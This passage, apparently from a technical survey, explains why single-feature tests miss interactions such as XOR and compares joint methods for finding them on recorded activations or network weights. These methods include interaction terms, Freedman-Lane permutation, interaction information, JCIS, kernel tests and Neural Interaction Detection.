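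A single-feature test can miss XOR even when the two features are correlated. With the shares in the table above, exactly one feature is present in 20% of the inputs that contain X₁ and in 20% of those that don't, so X₁ still has zero association with XOR.

With more features, cancellation can make an important feature rank below every irrelevant one. *Conditional Sure Independence Screening* (Barut, Fan and Verhasselt, 2012) gives the general condition for a linear score whose features all have variance 1. The covariance between a feature A and the score is zero when A's coefficient and the other features' coefficients, each multiplied by its feature's correlation with A, add up to zero.

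In an example from Barut and colleagues, 2,000 normally distributed variables all have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The first five have a coefficient of 3, the sixth has −7.5, and the rest have zero. The covariance with the score is 5.25 for each of the first five variables, 3.75 for each of the 1,994 irrelevant ones, and zero for the sixth, although its coefficient is the largest in absolute value. They drew 10,000 samples of 100 observations and concluded that marginal screening could not select the sixth variable. When they included the first five variables in the regression, the sixth stood out clearly, so the samples did contain evidence of its effect.

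### What simulations find

The derivations concern exact averages, while several simulation studies show how often real tests fail on finite samples. All of the studies generate their own response variable instead of using an internal direction of a trained network, but the tests work the same way on any list of scores.

Fang and colleagues simulated 3,000 independent normal variables and the response

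Y = X₁ + X₅ + X₁₀ + X₁X₁₅ + 1.5X₅X₂₀ + 2X₁₀X₂₅ + noise

X₁, X₅ and X₁₀ have main effects, while X₁₅, X₂₀ and X₂₅ act only through products. In 100 runs of 200 observations each, the researchers ranked the variables by several methods and kept the top 37. One method was the martingale difference correlation, a single-feature measure that is zero only if the mean of Y is the same at every value of the feature, so it can detect curved relations as well as straight ones.

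| Variable | How it acts | Kept, independent variables | Kept, correlated variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Main effect and product | 94% | 100% |
| X₅ | Main effect and product | 96% | 100% |
| X₁₀ | Main effect and product | 90% | 100% |
| X₁₅ | Product only, coefficient 1 | 1% | 97% |
| X₂₀ | Product only, coefficient 1.5 | 0% | 52% |
| X₂₅ | Product only, coefficient 2 | 3% | 14% |

A random selection of 37 of the 3,000 variables would include any given one 1.2% of the time, so when the variables were independent, the measure did no better than chance on the three that act only through products. Including all six would typically have required keeping about 2,660 of the 3,000. A method that also considered variables jointly kept X₂₅ in 77% of runs on data of the same design, but X₁₅ in only 11%.

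For the last column, neighbouring variables had a correlation of 0.9, which fell off with distance. Detection improved a great deal, but X₂₅, which has the strongest interaction, had the lowest detection rate. This is probably because the variables are correlated with neighbours that have main effects. X₁₅'s closeness to X₁₀ and X₅ alone gives it a covariance of about 1.17 with Y, compared with 0.69 for X₂₀ and 0.41 for X₂₅. By the same calculation, X₇, which has no effect but lies between X₅ and X₁₀, has a covariance of about 2.07. A screen that detects X₁₅ in this way identifies a variable that matters, but provides no evidence that it interacts with anything.

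Fang and colleagues also reproduced the linear kind of cancellation. They used five variables with a coefficient of 1 and a sixth whose negative coefficient exactly offsets its correlation with the other five. The single-feature measure dropped the sixth variable in all 100 runs at each of three levels of correlation.

Mnich and Rudnicki (2018), in *All-relevant feature selection using multidimensional filters with exhaustive search*, tested three-way parity with 5,000 simulated objects and 351 variables. Three base variables, spread evenly between −1 and 1, determined a binary response. The other variables included noisy copies of the base variables, 20 random weighted sums of them, and 300 irrelevant variables. The researchers divided each variable into three equal-sized categories, tested it by its mutual information with the response, and allowed a false discovery rate of 10%. They compared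 three rules for the response:

| Response is 1 when | Base variables found one at a time | Weighted sums found one at a time | Base variables found in triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁² + X₂² + X₃² > 0.9 (sphere) | 3 of 3 | 20 of 20 | 3 of 3 |
| X₁X₂X₃ < 0 (three-way XOR) | 0 of 3 | 10 of 20 | 3 of 3 |
| Product of three sine waves < 0 (checkerboard) | 0 of 3 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 3 |

The variables in the sphere also interact, since each matters most when the others bring the sum close to 0.9. But a large value of any one variable always makes a 1 more likely, so single-feature tests detect all three.

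For three-way XOR, the single-feature tests missed all three base variables, which generated the response, and instead found ten weighted sums of them. A sum can be associated with the response even when none of its variables is associated with it individually. If X₁ + X₂ + X₃ is close to 3, all three must be positive, so their product is positive and the response is 0. If the sum is close to −3, all three are negative and the response is 1. Tests of pairs found all three base variables only because the table also included these sums.

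Mnich and Rudnicki warn that explaining how the response arises from the single-feature results would produce a seriously flawed account. The same error could occur with patient data that include a severity index computed from several vital signs. The index might pass the test and become the label of a direction, even though the direction depends on a particular combination of those signs.

They also considered interaction information, which measures the information variables provide together beyond what they provide separately, but found it unreliable when the variables are correlated.

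A recent diagnostic shows that the choice of statistic matters, and that even a method meant to be more sophisticated can miss a joint effect. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose, in *MCIR*, a score for the information a feature provides about a model's output beyond what its neighbours provide. The method chooses neighbours partly by screening pairs of features for dependence. To find where this screening fails, they simulated two independent normal variables, X₁ and X₂, and derived three features from them. X₃ was the product of X₁ and X₂ plus noise, X₄ was sin(X₁) and X₅ was cos(X₂). The simulated model output was 2.5X₃ + 0.5X₄ − 0.5X₅ plus noise. They added 25 irrelevant features and ran the test 30 times, with 4,000 observations each time.

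The correlation between X₁ and X₁X₂ is zero, so pairwise correlation gives no basis for treating X₁ and X₃ as neighbours. When neighbours were chosen this way, the top five features by MCIR included on average only 37% of the five relevant ones. Ranking features by their individual mutual information with the output recovered all five in every run, as did ranking them by HSIC, another general measure of dependence.

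Single-feature testing succeeds here for two reasons. First, X₁ and X₂ also affect the output through the sine and cosine terms, which shift its mean. Second, the output is continuous, so the product makes its spread grow with the size of X₁ or X₂, and mutual information can detect that change in spread. If the output had been a binary XOR of the signs of X₁ and X₂, mutual information would have failed as well.

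### Do interacting features usually pass a marginal test?

Geneticists have a practical reason to hope that interacting variants also show effects when tested one at a time. A study with a million genetic variants has about 500 billion pairs, too many to test with adequate statistical power. *Two-stage testing for interactions in a high dimensional setting* (Jonker, van Schijndel and Cator, 2024) analyses a procedure that Kooperberg and colleagues proposed in 2008. The procedure first tests each variable separately and keeps those with small p-values, then tests for interactions only between the variables it kept. With a first-stage threshold of 0.001, about 1,000 of a million unrelated variants would pass by chance, leaving about 500,000 pairs to test.

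Jonker and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the test statistics in the two stages are independent in large samples, so the second stage needs a correction only for the pairs it tests. In their simulations, the two-stage method had more power than testing all pairs. If it works for genes, one might expect single-feature tests to also find most of the features that interact in an internal direction.

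The case for this is easy to see in a regression model with an interaction:

s = b₀ + b₁A + b₂B + b₃AB

If B is independent of A and has mean q, averaging over B gives A a slope of b₁ + b₃q. An interaction therefore normally changes the marginal association of both features. A's association vanishes only if b₁ = −b₃q, which should be rare unless something forces the coefficients to cancel. AND has b₁ = 0 and b₃ = 1, so the slope is q. XOR has b₁ = 1 and b₃ = −2, so the slope is 1 − 2q, as before.

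Centring the variables shows what the first stage actually detects. Let a = A − p and b = B − q, where p and q are the means of A and B. The same model becomes

s = constant + (b₁ + b₃q)a + (b₂ + b₃p)b + b₃ab

Centring the features leaves the interaction coefficient b₃ unchanged but changes the single-feature coefficients, which now equal the slopes that marginal tests estimate. The product ab contributes nothing to either test, so a marginal test has no power to detect the centred interaction itself. It detects the features of an AND because, when the features are balanced, main effects account for two thirds of the AND's variance.

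For the marginal association to disappear, X₂ must already have a mean of zero when the function multiplies it. Fang and colleagues call this condition mild because one can standardise the variables, but subtracting a column's mean after recording the scores does not change the scores, so any marginal association remains. The condition could realistically hold for a neural network, since engineers commonly standardise the columns of a table before the network receives them. A direction that multiplied two independent standardised columns would show no mean association with either.

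The counter-argument therefore rests on how often interacting features also have main effects after centring. One theoretical result gives some reason to expect main effects in what a model learns. *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning* (Ruan, Liu and Jordan, 2025) studies a model that learns a weight for each input feature together with a flexible function of the weighted features. If a feature acts only through an interaction, and its weight and its partners' weights are all zero, a small change in its weight need not improve the fit. The same change does improve the fit once the partners' weights are well away from zero. If neural networks learn in a similar way, they may learn features with main effects first and pure interactions late or never. But the result describes where training can settle in a kernel model, not the path it takes, and it does not bear directly on what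 a particular direction in a neural network computes.

Even where main effects exist, they may be too small to pass the first stage. Jonker and colleagues acknowledge that a strict threshold risks dropping variables that act through an interaction. Both members of a pair must also pass. If each has an independent 80% chance of passing, the pair reaches the second stage 64% of the time. In the XOR example with A at 50% and B at 45%, A passes easily in a large sample but B passes only by chance, so the procedure usually doesn't test the pair.

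A looser threshold helps features with weak main effects, but it does little for a pure interaction. At a first-stage threshold of 0.2, a feature with no marginal association passes one time in five, the same as any irrelevant feature, and both features in such a pair pass about one time in 25.

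## Testing features jointly on recorded activations

A researcher can also use the table of inputs and activation scores from single-feature tests to test features together. The methods in this section need only that table, not the model's weights or new runs of the model. Statisticians developed most of them for outcomes such as a disease or a class label, and the studies described here used recorded outcomes or simulated data, not internal directions. An activation score can replace the outcome, but the methods' error rates on real directions are unknown.

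### Testing an interaction term

The standard method fits the regression with a product term from the previous section:

s = b₀ + b₁A + b₂B + b₃AB + residual

The researcher divides the estimate of b₃ by its standard error to test whether b₃ is zero. If both features are binary, the estimate is the interaction contrast, calculated from the average scores for the four combinations. The residual comes from all the features that the regression leaves out, not from measurement noise, because a trained network normally gives the same input the same score every time.

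If the residuals have standard deviation σ, the standard error of the contrast is

σ × √(1/n₁₁ + 1/n₁₀ + 1/n₀₁ + 1/n₀₀)

where n₁₁ is the number of inputs with both features, and so on. The rarest combination matters most. If two independent words each occur in 5% of 10,000 inputs, only about 25 inputs contain both. Even with balanced features, the standard error is twice that of a difference in means, so detecting an interaction contrast takes four times as many inputs as detecting a main effect of the same size.

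Two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) extends the test to features with several categories. It fits a row effect plus a column effect to a grid of average scores, then compares the remaining variation between cells with the variation within cells. With two binary features, it gives the same p-value as the regression.

For continuous features, a regression with a product term and an ANOVA on binned values can disagree, because a single product term captures only one shape of interaction. Suppose the score is x₁²x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables. The best value of b₃, the coefficient on the product x₁x₂, is then zero, even though the effect of x₂ depends strongly on x₁. The ANOVA can detect this interaction because x₂ has a larger effect in the outer bins of x₁ than in the middle ones.

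The product term can also produce a false interaction. If the score is x₁² and x₂ has a correlation of 0.5 with x₁, the regression gives b₃ = 0.8, even though x₂ does not affect the score. This happens because the product is correlated with x₁², which the regression omits, and adding an x₁² term removes the error. Omitting a column can have the same effect. If shock is common only among patients who have both fever and low blood pressure, a direction that depends only on a "shock" column could appear to combine the two when the regression leaves that column out.

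### Shuffling without losing the main effects

The usual p-value for b₃ assumes residuals with a constant spread, which is unrealistic for a latent that is zero on most inputs. The permutation test that works for one feature gives the wrong null distribution for an interaction, because shuffling the scores, or either feature, destroys main effects along with the interaction. It therefore tests the null hypothesis that the features have no effect of any kind, rather than the hypothesis that their effects are additive. *AprioriGWAS, a New Pattern Mining Strategy for Detecting Genetic Variants* warns that neither ordinary permutation nor the traditional conditional kind is valid for interactions between genes.

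The resulting error can hide a real interaction or suggest a false one. Suppose the score is 3A plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and A is present in half the inputs. Shuffling turns A's main effect into extra noise, which makes the null distribution of the contrast about 1.8 times too wide, so the test can miss a real interaction. If the researcher instead uses the mutual information between the score and the pair (A, B), almost any B will give a significant result, because A alone is informative about the score.

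David Freedman and David Lane proposed a remedy in 1983, which is to shuffle only what the additive model fails to explain:

1. Fit the additive model s = b₀ + b₁A + b₂B, and save the fitted values and the residuals.
2. Shuffle the residuals among the rows and add them to the fitted values. The new scores keep the main effects but have no systematic interaction.
3. Fit the model with the product term to the new scores, and record the test statistic for b₃.
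4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of statistics at least as extreme as the one from the original scores.

This test is approximate because the residuals are only estimates of the true errors. *Covariate-adjusted Fisher randomization tests for the average treatment effect* (2020) notes that Freedman and Lane offered the procedure as a way to interpret a reported significance level, not as a formal test. It has since become standard, and *Global quantile regression* (2023) cites comparisons that found it the closest to exact of several approximate methods. According to *An Empirical Comparison of Parametric and Permutation Tests for Regression Analysis* (2017), Freedman and Lane advised against it when a covariate has large outliers or is nearly collinear with the variable under test. *Multiple testing* notes that the procedure also combines well with resampling-based corrections,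 such as the max-statistic correction.

The method works less well for sparse latents, because the residuals are often tiny where the latent is inactive and large where it is active, and shuffling mixes the two. One can instead record only whether the latent is active and simulate data with no interactions. A breast cancer study, *Assessing interactions between the associations of common genetic susceptibility variants, reproductive history*, used this kind of simulation to test 72 possible interactions. The researchers fitted a logistic regression with main effects only, drew new case or control labels from its predicted probabilities to make 10,000 datasets, and repeated the interaction tests on each. The p-values matched those from a permutation test to two decimal places.

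The additive model doesn't have to be linear. *Gene–gene interaction detection with deep learning* trains a neural network that can represent only main effects, shuffles its residuals, and adds them back to its predictions. The same approach would suit a direction whose main effects are curved.

### Interaction information

Interaction information measures how much more two features reveal about the score together than the sum of what each reveals alone:

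I(A,B;s) − I(A;s) − I(B;s)

I(A;s) is the mutual information between A and the score, and I(A,B;s) is the mutual information between the pair and the score. The table gives the values in bits for the running example, in which A and B are independent and balanced, and for two other scores.

| Score | Values at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | Interaction contrast | I(A;s) | I(B;s) | I(A,B;s) | Interaction information |
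|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0, 1, 1, 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | +1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Average | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A + 2B | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A + 2B + AB | 0, 1, 2, 4 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The plain average is additive, yet it has more interaction information than AND. A score of 0.5 means that exactly one feature is present but not which one, so A becomes more informative about the score once B is known. Doubling B's weight removes this ambiguity, and the interaction information falls to zero. The score in the last row isn't additive, but its interaction information is still zero because each feature can be determined from the score alone.

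Synergy and non-additivity are therefore different properties. To check whether a sum of single-feature effects describes a direction, a researcher should test the contrast. Interaction information is more useful for finding features that look irrelevant alone but matter together.

### Partial information decomposition

Interaction information can also be negative. If A and B are copies of each other and the score equals A, each feature provides the same bit, and the result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, aims to separate this kind of overlap from synergy. It divides what two features reveal into unique, redundant and synergistic parts:

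- I(A;s) = unique to A + redundant
- I(B;s) = unique to B + redundant
- I(A,B;s) = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic

Subtracting the first two lines from the third shows that interaction information equals synergy minus redundancy, so the two can cancel. Suppose A and B each consist of two bits and have the same first bit, and the score consists of that shared bit and the XOR of their second bits. Redundancy and synergy are then one bit each, so the interaction information is zero.

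With three equations and four unknowns, the solution is not always unique. For XOR, neither feature is informative alone, so if no part can be negative, the whole bit is synergy. For AND, the redundancy could be anything from 0 to 0.31 bits, which puts the synergy anywhere from 0.19 to 0.5 bits. Picking one value requires a further definition of redundancy, and there is no agreed one.

Much of the disagreement is about whether independent features can be redundant. One view is that they can't, because they have nothing in common. But the absence of either A or B is enough to show that an AND score is 0, which is a reason to count some of their information as shared, or "mechanistically redundant". *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) proves that three proposed properties of redundancy together rule out mechanistic redundancy, so anyone who accepts it must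 give up at least one of those properties.

Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that no decomposition can satisfy three more basic requirements at once, although ordinary mutual information does. The first is that no part is negative, and the second is that relabelling the values of a variable changes nothing. The third is a chain rule, under which information about a two-part target equals information about the first part plus information about the second once the first is known. The conflict would matter to someone studying a whole layer, who might want to add up the synergy neuron by neuron.

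With three features, a decomposition has 18 parts but only 7 equations to determine them. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two systems that have identical parts under its axioms but different total information. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using two random bits and their XOR as sources, and all three as the target. In that system, the total information is 2 bits, but the parts add up to more. The synergy measured for a direction therefore depends on the chosen measure, except in cases like XOR, where interaction information is already enough.

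### Ranking pairs with IAIML

Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, uses interaction information to find pairs of features that single-feature screening would discard. The method, IAIML, builds a small, readable classifier for tables. Krishnamoorthy defines a pair as having an interaction-only signal when each feature's mutual information with the label is below a small threshold and the pair's joint mutual information with the label is above a much larger one.

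To find such pairs, IAIML divides each feature into four bins with equal numbers of rows. For every pair, it then counts the rows in each combination of bins and label (32 combinations for a binary label) and calculates the interaction information from the counts. Each feature's score is that of its highest-scoring pair, and IAIML keeps the highest-scoring features and their partners. One version of the classifier, IAIML-R, includes them in a search for rules such as "A is high and B is low". The other, IAIML-A, adds each pair's product, sum, difference and absolute difference as new columns.

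The coarse grid keeps the cells reasonably full, but the scores are for ranking, not significance testing. Krishnamoorthy proves a bound on their estimation error, but it is very loose. The bound requires about 39 million rows to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 0.14 bits for all 2,016 pairs of 64 features.

Krishnamoorthy compared the two versions with four other models on 24 real datasets and 16 synthetic ones. The four were XGBoost and LightGBM, which are large ensembles of decision trees; RuleFit, which extracts rules from such trees; and an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up single-feature curves and selected pairwise terms. Components are the fitted units a reader would have to inspect, such as rules, tree leaves or table cells.

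| Model | Mean AUROC, 40 datasets | Mean components | AUROC, two pairs among 100 features | AUROC, modular arithmetic | AUROC, three-way parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.919 | 3,273 | 0.956 | 1.000 | 0.507 |
| LightGBM | 0.917 | 3,415 | 0.870 | 1.000 | 0.507 |
| XGBoost | 0.917 | 1,708 | 0.881 | 0.999 | 0.503 |
| RuleFit | 0.912 | 131 | 0.878 | 1.000 | 0.508 |
| IAIML-R | 0.911 | 122 | 0.921 | 0.997 | 0.518 |
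| IAIML-A | 0.905 | 120 | 0.960 | 0.710 | 0.507 |

IAIML-A did best when two interacting pairs were hidden among 100 features, although its lead over EBM was only 0.004. The clearest evidence that the pair score helps comes from replacing it with single-feature information gain and leaving the rest of the method unchanged, which lowered mean AUROC from 0.902 to 0.853.

Every model was close to chance on the parity dataset, whose label depends on two groups of three features. No pairwise score can detect such a signal. On the modular arithmetic dataset, the label does depend on pairs, and the rules of IAIML-R fit the pattern, but none of IAIML-A's four formulas does. To explain a direction, a method must be able to express how two features combine as well as find the right pair.

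To use the pair score on a direction, a researcher would also have to bin the activation score, and the choice of bins can change the result. For example, cutting the average direction at 0.75 turns it into AND and lowers its interaction information from 0.5 to 0.19 bits.

### Screening with a three-way correlation

Joint cumulant interaction screening (JCIS) works with continuous scores directly. Reese, Dai and Fu (2018), in *Strong Sure Screening of Ultra-high Dimensional Categorical Data*, extend the ordinary correlation coefficient to three variables:

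R = |average of (A − Ā)(B − B̄)(s − s̄)| / (SD of A × SD of B × SD of s)

where a bar denotes a mean and SD a standard deviation. JCIS calculates R for every pair and ranks the pairs. In the running example, R is 1 for XOR, 0.58 for AND and OR, and 0 for the average. Unlike interaction information, it correctly gives the additive score a zero. Its square is the share of the score's variance that is due to the interaction.

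Reese and colleagues compared JCIS with two earlier screening methods, GPC and iFORM, in four simulations of 100 datasets each. In the first, they generated 1,000 balanced binary features for 200 observations and set the response to X₁X₂. JCIS ranked this pair first in every dataset, while GPC gave it a median rank of 1,306 out of 499,500 pairs. A single-feature test would also find both features easily, because the product of two binary features is their logical AND, although Reese and colleagues describe this as a case without main effects.

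The third simulation is a better test of pure interactions. The features were normal variables with a mean of zero, and the response was X₁X₂ + X₃X₄. JCIS placed both pairs in its top five in every dataset, and iFORM never found either pair because it looks for main effects first. With main effects added and only 100 observations of 500 features, JCIS found both pairs in 84% of datasets, compared with 9% for iFORM. Neither response contained any noise, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for a direction that also depends on many other features.

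Like the product term in a regression, R is zero for x₁²x₂ when the features are independent and normal, even though they interact. R can also be high when features are correlated but don't interact. If the score is x₁², and x₂ doesn't affect it but has a correlation of 0.5 with x₁, R is 0.71, which is higher than for AND.

This may have affected the study's genetic data, which covered 731,442 variants in 4,099 women with and without polycystic ovary syndrome. In a preliminary check of 13 chromosomes, about 300,000 pairs from the same chromosome scored higher than the best pair from different chromosomes. Reese and colleagues did not establish why, but nearby variants are often correlated, which could raise R without any interaction. The best two-variant model they built from the selected variants had a balanced accuracy of 53.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

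### Kernel tests of three variables

A kernel test can detect many shapes of joint effect without a formula for any of them. Sejdinovic, Gretton and Bergsma (2013), in *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions*, base theirs on a quantity called the Lancaster interaction. For two features and a score, it is

P(A,B,s) − P(A,B)P(s) − P(A,s)P(B) − P(B,s)P(A) + 2P(A)P(B)P(s)

where P(A,B,s) is the joint distribution of all three variables and the other terms are products of simpler distributions. The expression is zero whenever one of the variables is independent of the other two taken together.

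A kernel is a function that measures how similar two values are. For each variable, the researcher fills a matrix with the similarity between its values on each pair of inputs, then centres the matrix so that every row and column averages zero. The researcher then multiplies the three matrices entry by entry and averages the result to get the test statistic. In effect, this tests for a three-way covariance between any functions of A, B and s that the kernel can represent, whereas JCIS uses only the variables themselves. The kernel test can therefore detect x₁²x₂.

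The null hypothesis is that at least one variable is independent of the other two. To reject it, the researcher has to rule out three cases: the score is independent of the pair, A is independent of B and the score, or B is independent of A and the score. Additivity is not one of these cases. For the average direction, the Lancaster interaction at A = 1, B = 1, s = 1 is 1/16, so with enough data the test will reject the null even though the score is purely additive. Like interaction information, the test detects joint dependence.

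A nonsignificant result is also hard to interpret. Sejdinovic and colleagues give an example with three binary variables in which (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) each have probability 0.2 and the other six combinations each have probability 0.1. The Lancaster interaction is zero, yet no variable is independent of the other two. If the first two variables indicate whether each feature is present and the third whether a latent is active, the latent's probability of activation is 1/3 with neither feature, 1/2 with one and 2/3 with both, so the effects of the two features are additive.

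In one of their simulations, the score had the same sign as X₁Y₁, a continuous version of XOR, and the researchers added more and more irrelevant dimensions. The Lancaster test detected the dependence in higher dimensions than an ordinary kernel test of the pair against the score did. It also did better in high dimensions when the features had weak effects of their own.

Testing three features A, B and C with a score involves four variables. The Lancaster formula no longer works here, because it can be nonzero merely because A correlates with B and C correlates with the score. Bernd Streitberg's corrected formula sums over every way of dividing the variables into groups (15 ways for four variables, 52 for five). *Interaction Measures, Partition Lattices and Kernel Tests for High-Order Interactions* (2023) develops kernel tests based on this approach. In *Marginal and Interactive Feature Screening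 of Ultra-high Dimensional Feature Spaces*, Reese (2019) proposes an extension of JCIS to larger groups of features, but it has the same problem as the Lancaster formula because it still averages a simple product of centred variables. His simulations cover only pairs, for computational reasons.

### The size of the search

With the 64 input columns and 4,608 neurons of the ConceptTracer study, testing everything would take the following numbers of tests:

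| Features tested together | Tests per neuron | Tests for 4,608 neurons | Bonferroni threshold for all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 294,912 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 2,016 | 9,289,728 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 3 | 41,664 | 191,987,712 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The stricter threshold increases the number of inputs needed by far less than the number of tests. For 80% power, a pair needs about 5.7 times as many inputs at the threshold for 9.3 million tests as at 0.05, and a triple needs about 6.5 times as many at its own threshold. Someone studying a language model can often run more text through it, whereas a geneticist can't easily recruit six times as many patients. Computation and rare combinations are likely to be greater obstacles than the number of inputs. With 7,512 rows, counting every pair once means reading about 70 billion table entries, which is manageable, but a thousand permutations would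 require a thousand times as many reads. A kernel test needs matrices with 56 million entries each, so it suits a shortlist better than a full search.

Two-stage screening tests only pairs whose features each passed a single-feature test. If 10 of the 64 columns pass for a neuron, 45 pairs remain instead of 2,016. The Bonferroni threshold for that neuron rises from 0.000025 to 0.0011, and detecting an interaction takes about a third fewer inputs.

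In simulations by Jonker and colleagues with 2,000 people and 3,000 genetic markers, two-stage screening gained power when the two interacting markers had no separate effects, or had separate effects in the same direction as the interaction. When the separate effects opposed the interaction, two-stage screening lost power for large interactions, and testing every pair was better. This happened because of the cancellation described in the previous section. The markers were independent with a mean of 0.4, so a separate effect of −0.5 and an interaction of 1 leave a slope of only −0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = −0.1 for the first stage to detect.

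The procedure's error guarantee is also limited, because Jonker and colleagues prove it only for the case in which none of the screened features has a main effect or an interaction. Known main effects have to go into both stages as fixed terms. Most directions worth explaining will have some main effects, and a researcher still looking for them can't include them in advance.

The result can also depend on the first threshold. In data on 1,451 bladder cancer patients and 670,542 markers, there were no significant interactions with a threshold of 0.0001. With a threshold of 0.001 there was one, which had a corrected p-value of 0.026 and no known biological meaning.

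For a table of 64 columns, screening features individually first is hard to justify, since testing all 2,016 pairs is feasible and the screening usually discards pure interactions. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 1.25 billion pairs per direction, so a shortlist is unavoidable. IAIML can make one without relying on single-feature associations, by choosing a fixed set of anchor features and scoring only the pairs that include at least one of them. With 100 anchors, this leaves about 5 million pairs but misses every interaction between two features outside the set.

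## Reading interactions from weights and second derivatives

A table of inputs and scores may contain few examples of a rare combination of features, and searching it requires testing each combination separately. Someone with access to the model can instead look for interactions in its weights or derivatives. Researchers tested most of these methods on final outputs, but they can be adapted to an internal direction with small changes.

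### Neural Interaction Detection

Two features can interact only if some nonlinear hidden unit depends on both. If no unit does, the score is a weighted sum of terms that each depend on at most one of the two features, so by definition the features do not interact. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) proved this for feedforward networks in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* and based a method on it, Neural Interaction Detection (NID).

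Almost all weights in a trained network are nonzero, so almost every unit depends on every feature, and NID has to measure how strongly. For a pair of features, it takes three steps:

1. For each unit in the first hidden layer, take the absolute values of its weights from the two features and keep the smaller one.
2. Compute the unit's influence on the output. For each path from the unit to the output, multiply the absolute values of the weights along it, then add up the paths.
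3. Multiply the smaller weight by the influence, and add up the results over all units.

The influence is an upper limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the hidden unit, if no activation function has a slope above 1. The smaller weight matters because a unit with no weight from one of the features can't create an interaction between them, however large its other weight is. When Tsang and colleagues approximated ReLU(α₁x₁ + α₂x₂) by a quadratic for inputs between −1 and 1, the coefficient of x₁x₂ was always between 0.6 and 0.75 times the smaller of the two weights.

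The output weights enter only at the end of each path. To score interactions on an internal direction, one can cut the network at the chosen layer and use the entries of w in their place. For a direction in the first hidden layer, the influence of unit k is then |wₖ|, and the score for A and B is

Σₖ |wₖ| × min(|weight from A to unit k|, |weight from B to unit k|)

In the two-neuron layer from earlier, h₁ = ReLU(A + B) and h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1). Both features have a weight of 1 into each neuron, so the NID score is |w₁| + |w₂|.

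| Direction | w | NID score | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | (1, −2) | 3 | −2 |
| OR | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 |
| AND | (0, 1) | 1 | +1 |
| A + B | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Average | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |

NID ranks XOR first, as it should, but it gives the additive score A + B the same value as AND. The neurons for A + B and AND have identical incoming weights and differ only in the AND neuron's constant −1, which NID ignores. With inputs of 0 and 1, the A + B neuron just adds because its ReLU never receives a negative value, while the AND neuron outputs zero until A + B exceeds 1.

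The quadratic approximation behind using the smaller weight assumes no constant and inputs centred on zero. With inputs of −1 and +1, A and B do interact in ReLU(A + B), and the score NID gives them would be justified. NID therefore measures whether the weights could produce an interaction, but whether they do depends on the constants and the actual inputs. For a direction in the first hidden layer, a partial remedy is to run real inputs through the network and drop any ReLU unit that is always on or always off, since it adds no interaction on those inputs.

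The absolute values can also produce false positives. A direction's contrast is the sum of the neurons' signed contrasts weighted by w, so interactions in different neurons can cancel. Tsang and colleagues give the example ReLU(A + B) − ReLU(−A − B), which equals A + B for every input but has an NID score of 2. They consider exact cancellation highly unlikely in a trained network. Cancellation may matter more for internal directions, because a researcher can choose any w. In a layer of 768 neurons, the directions with zero contrast for a given pair form a space of at least 767 dimensions, and NID gives nearly all of them a positive score.

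A network could also compute A + B as ReLU(A) + ReLU(B) on these inputs, and NID would then give a score of zero. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) criticise NID for depending on how the network implements a function. This dependence could be useful for studying the network's internal computation, but it is an error if the goal is to describe which inputs activate a direction.

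### How well NID finds known interactions

Tsang and colleagues tested NID on ten formulas that mixed pairwise and higher-order interactions among ten variables. For each formula, they generated 30,000 data points, trained networks with four hidden layers on a third of them, and ranked all 45 pairs of variables. The AUROC is the chance that an interacting pair ranks above a non-interacting one. In a second version, they added a small separate network for each feature to absorb its main effect.

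| Formula | Two-way ANOVA | Additive Groves | NID | NID with main-effect networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F₄ | 0.56 | 0.999 | 0.85 | 0.996 |
| F₅ | 0.54 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F₆ | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Average of all ten | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Additive Groves tests each interaction by comparing a model made of regression trees with a version that can't represent the interaction. It took orders of magnitude longer than NID. The main-effect networks improved NID's results on F₄, where the plain network had mixed main effects into its hidden units, producing false interactions. They made the results worse on F₆, which contains √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²). A sum of three parabolas, one per variable, approximates this term well, so the main-effect networks fit an actual interaction as if it were main effects.

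In a larger test with 1,000 features and 10,000 data points, NID separated 950 true pairs from the rest with an AUROC of 0.984. It can also search for larger groups with little computation. At each unit, it sorts the features by weight and considers only the top two, the top three and so on, which gives 63 candidates per unit for a table of 64 columns. However, it often reports x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, which contains only pairwise interactions, as a single three-way interaction. Correlated features can also make it report false interactions or miss real ones.

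These results may be optimistic for internal directions. Tsang and colleagues trained their networks to be read in this way, using a penalty that pushed unneeded weights towards zero, but a model trained for another purpose may have had no such penalty. Alternatively, one can train a new network to predict the activation score from the raw features, then apply NID to that network. This works for a direction in any kind of model, but the interactions it finds are those of the new network, which may have learned only part of the original function. In either case, NID ranks interactions without giving an error rate. A later method, DeepROCK, tries to address this by controlling the false discovery rate.

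### Persistence Interaction Detection

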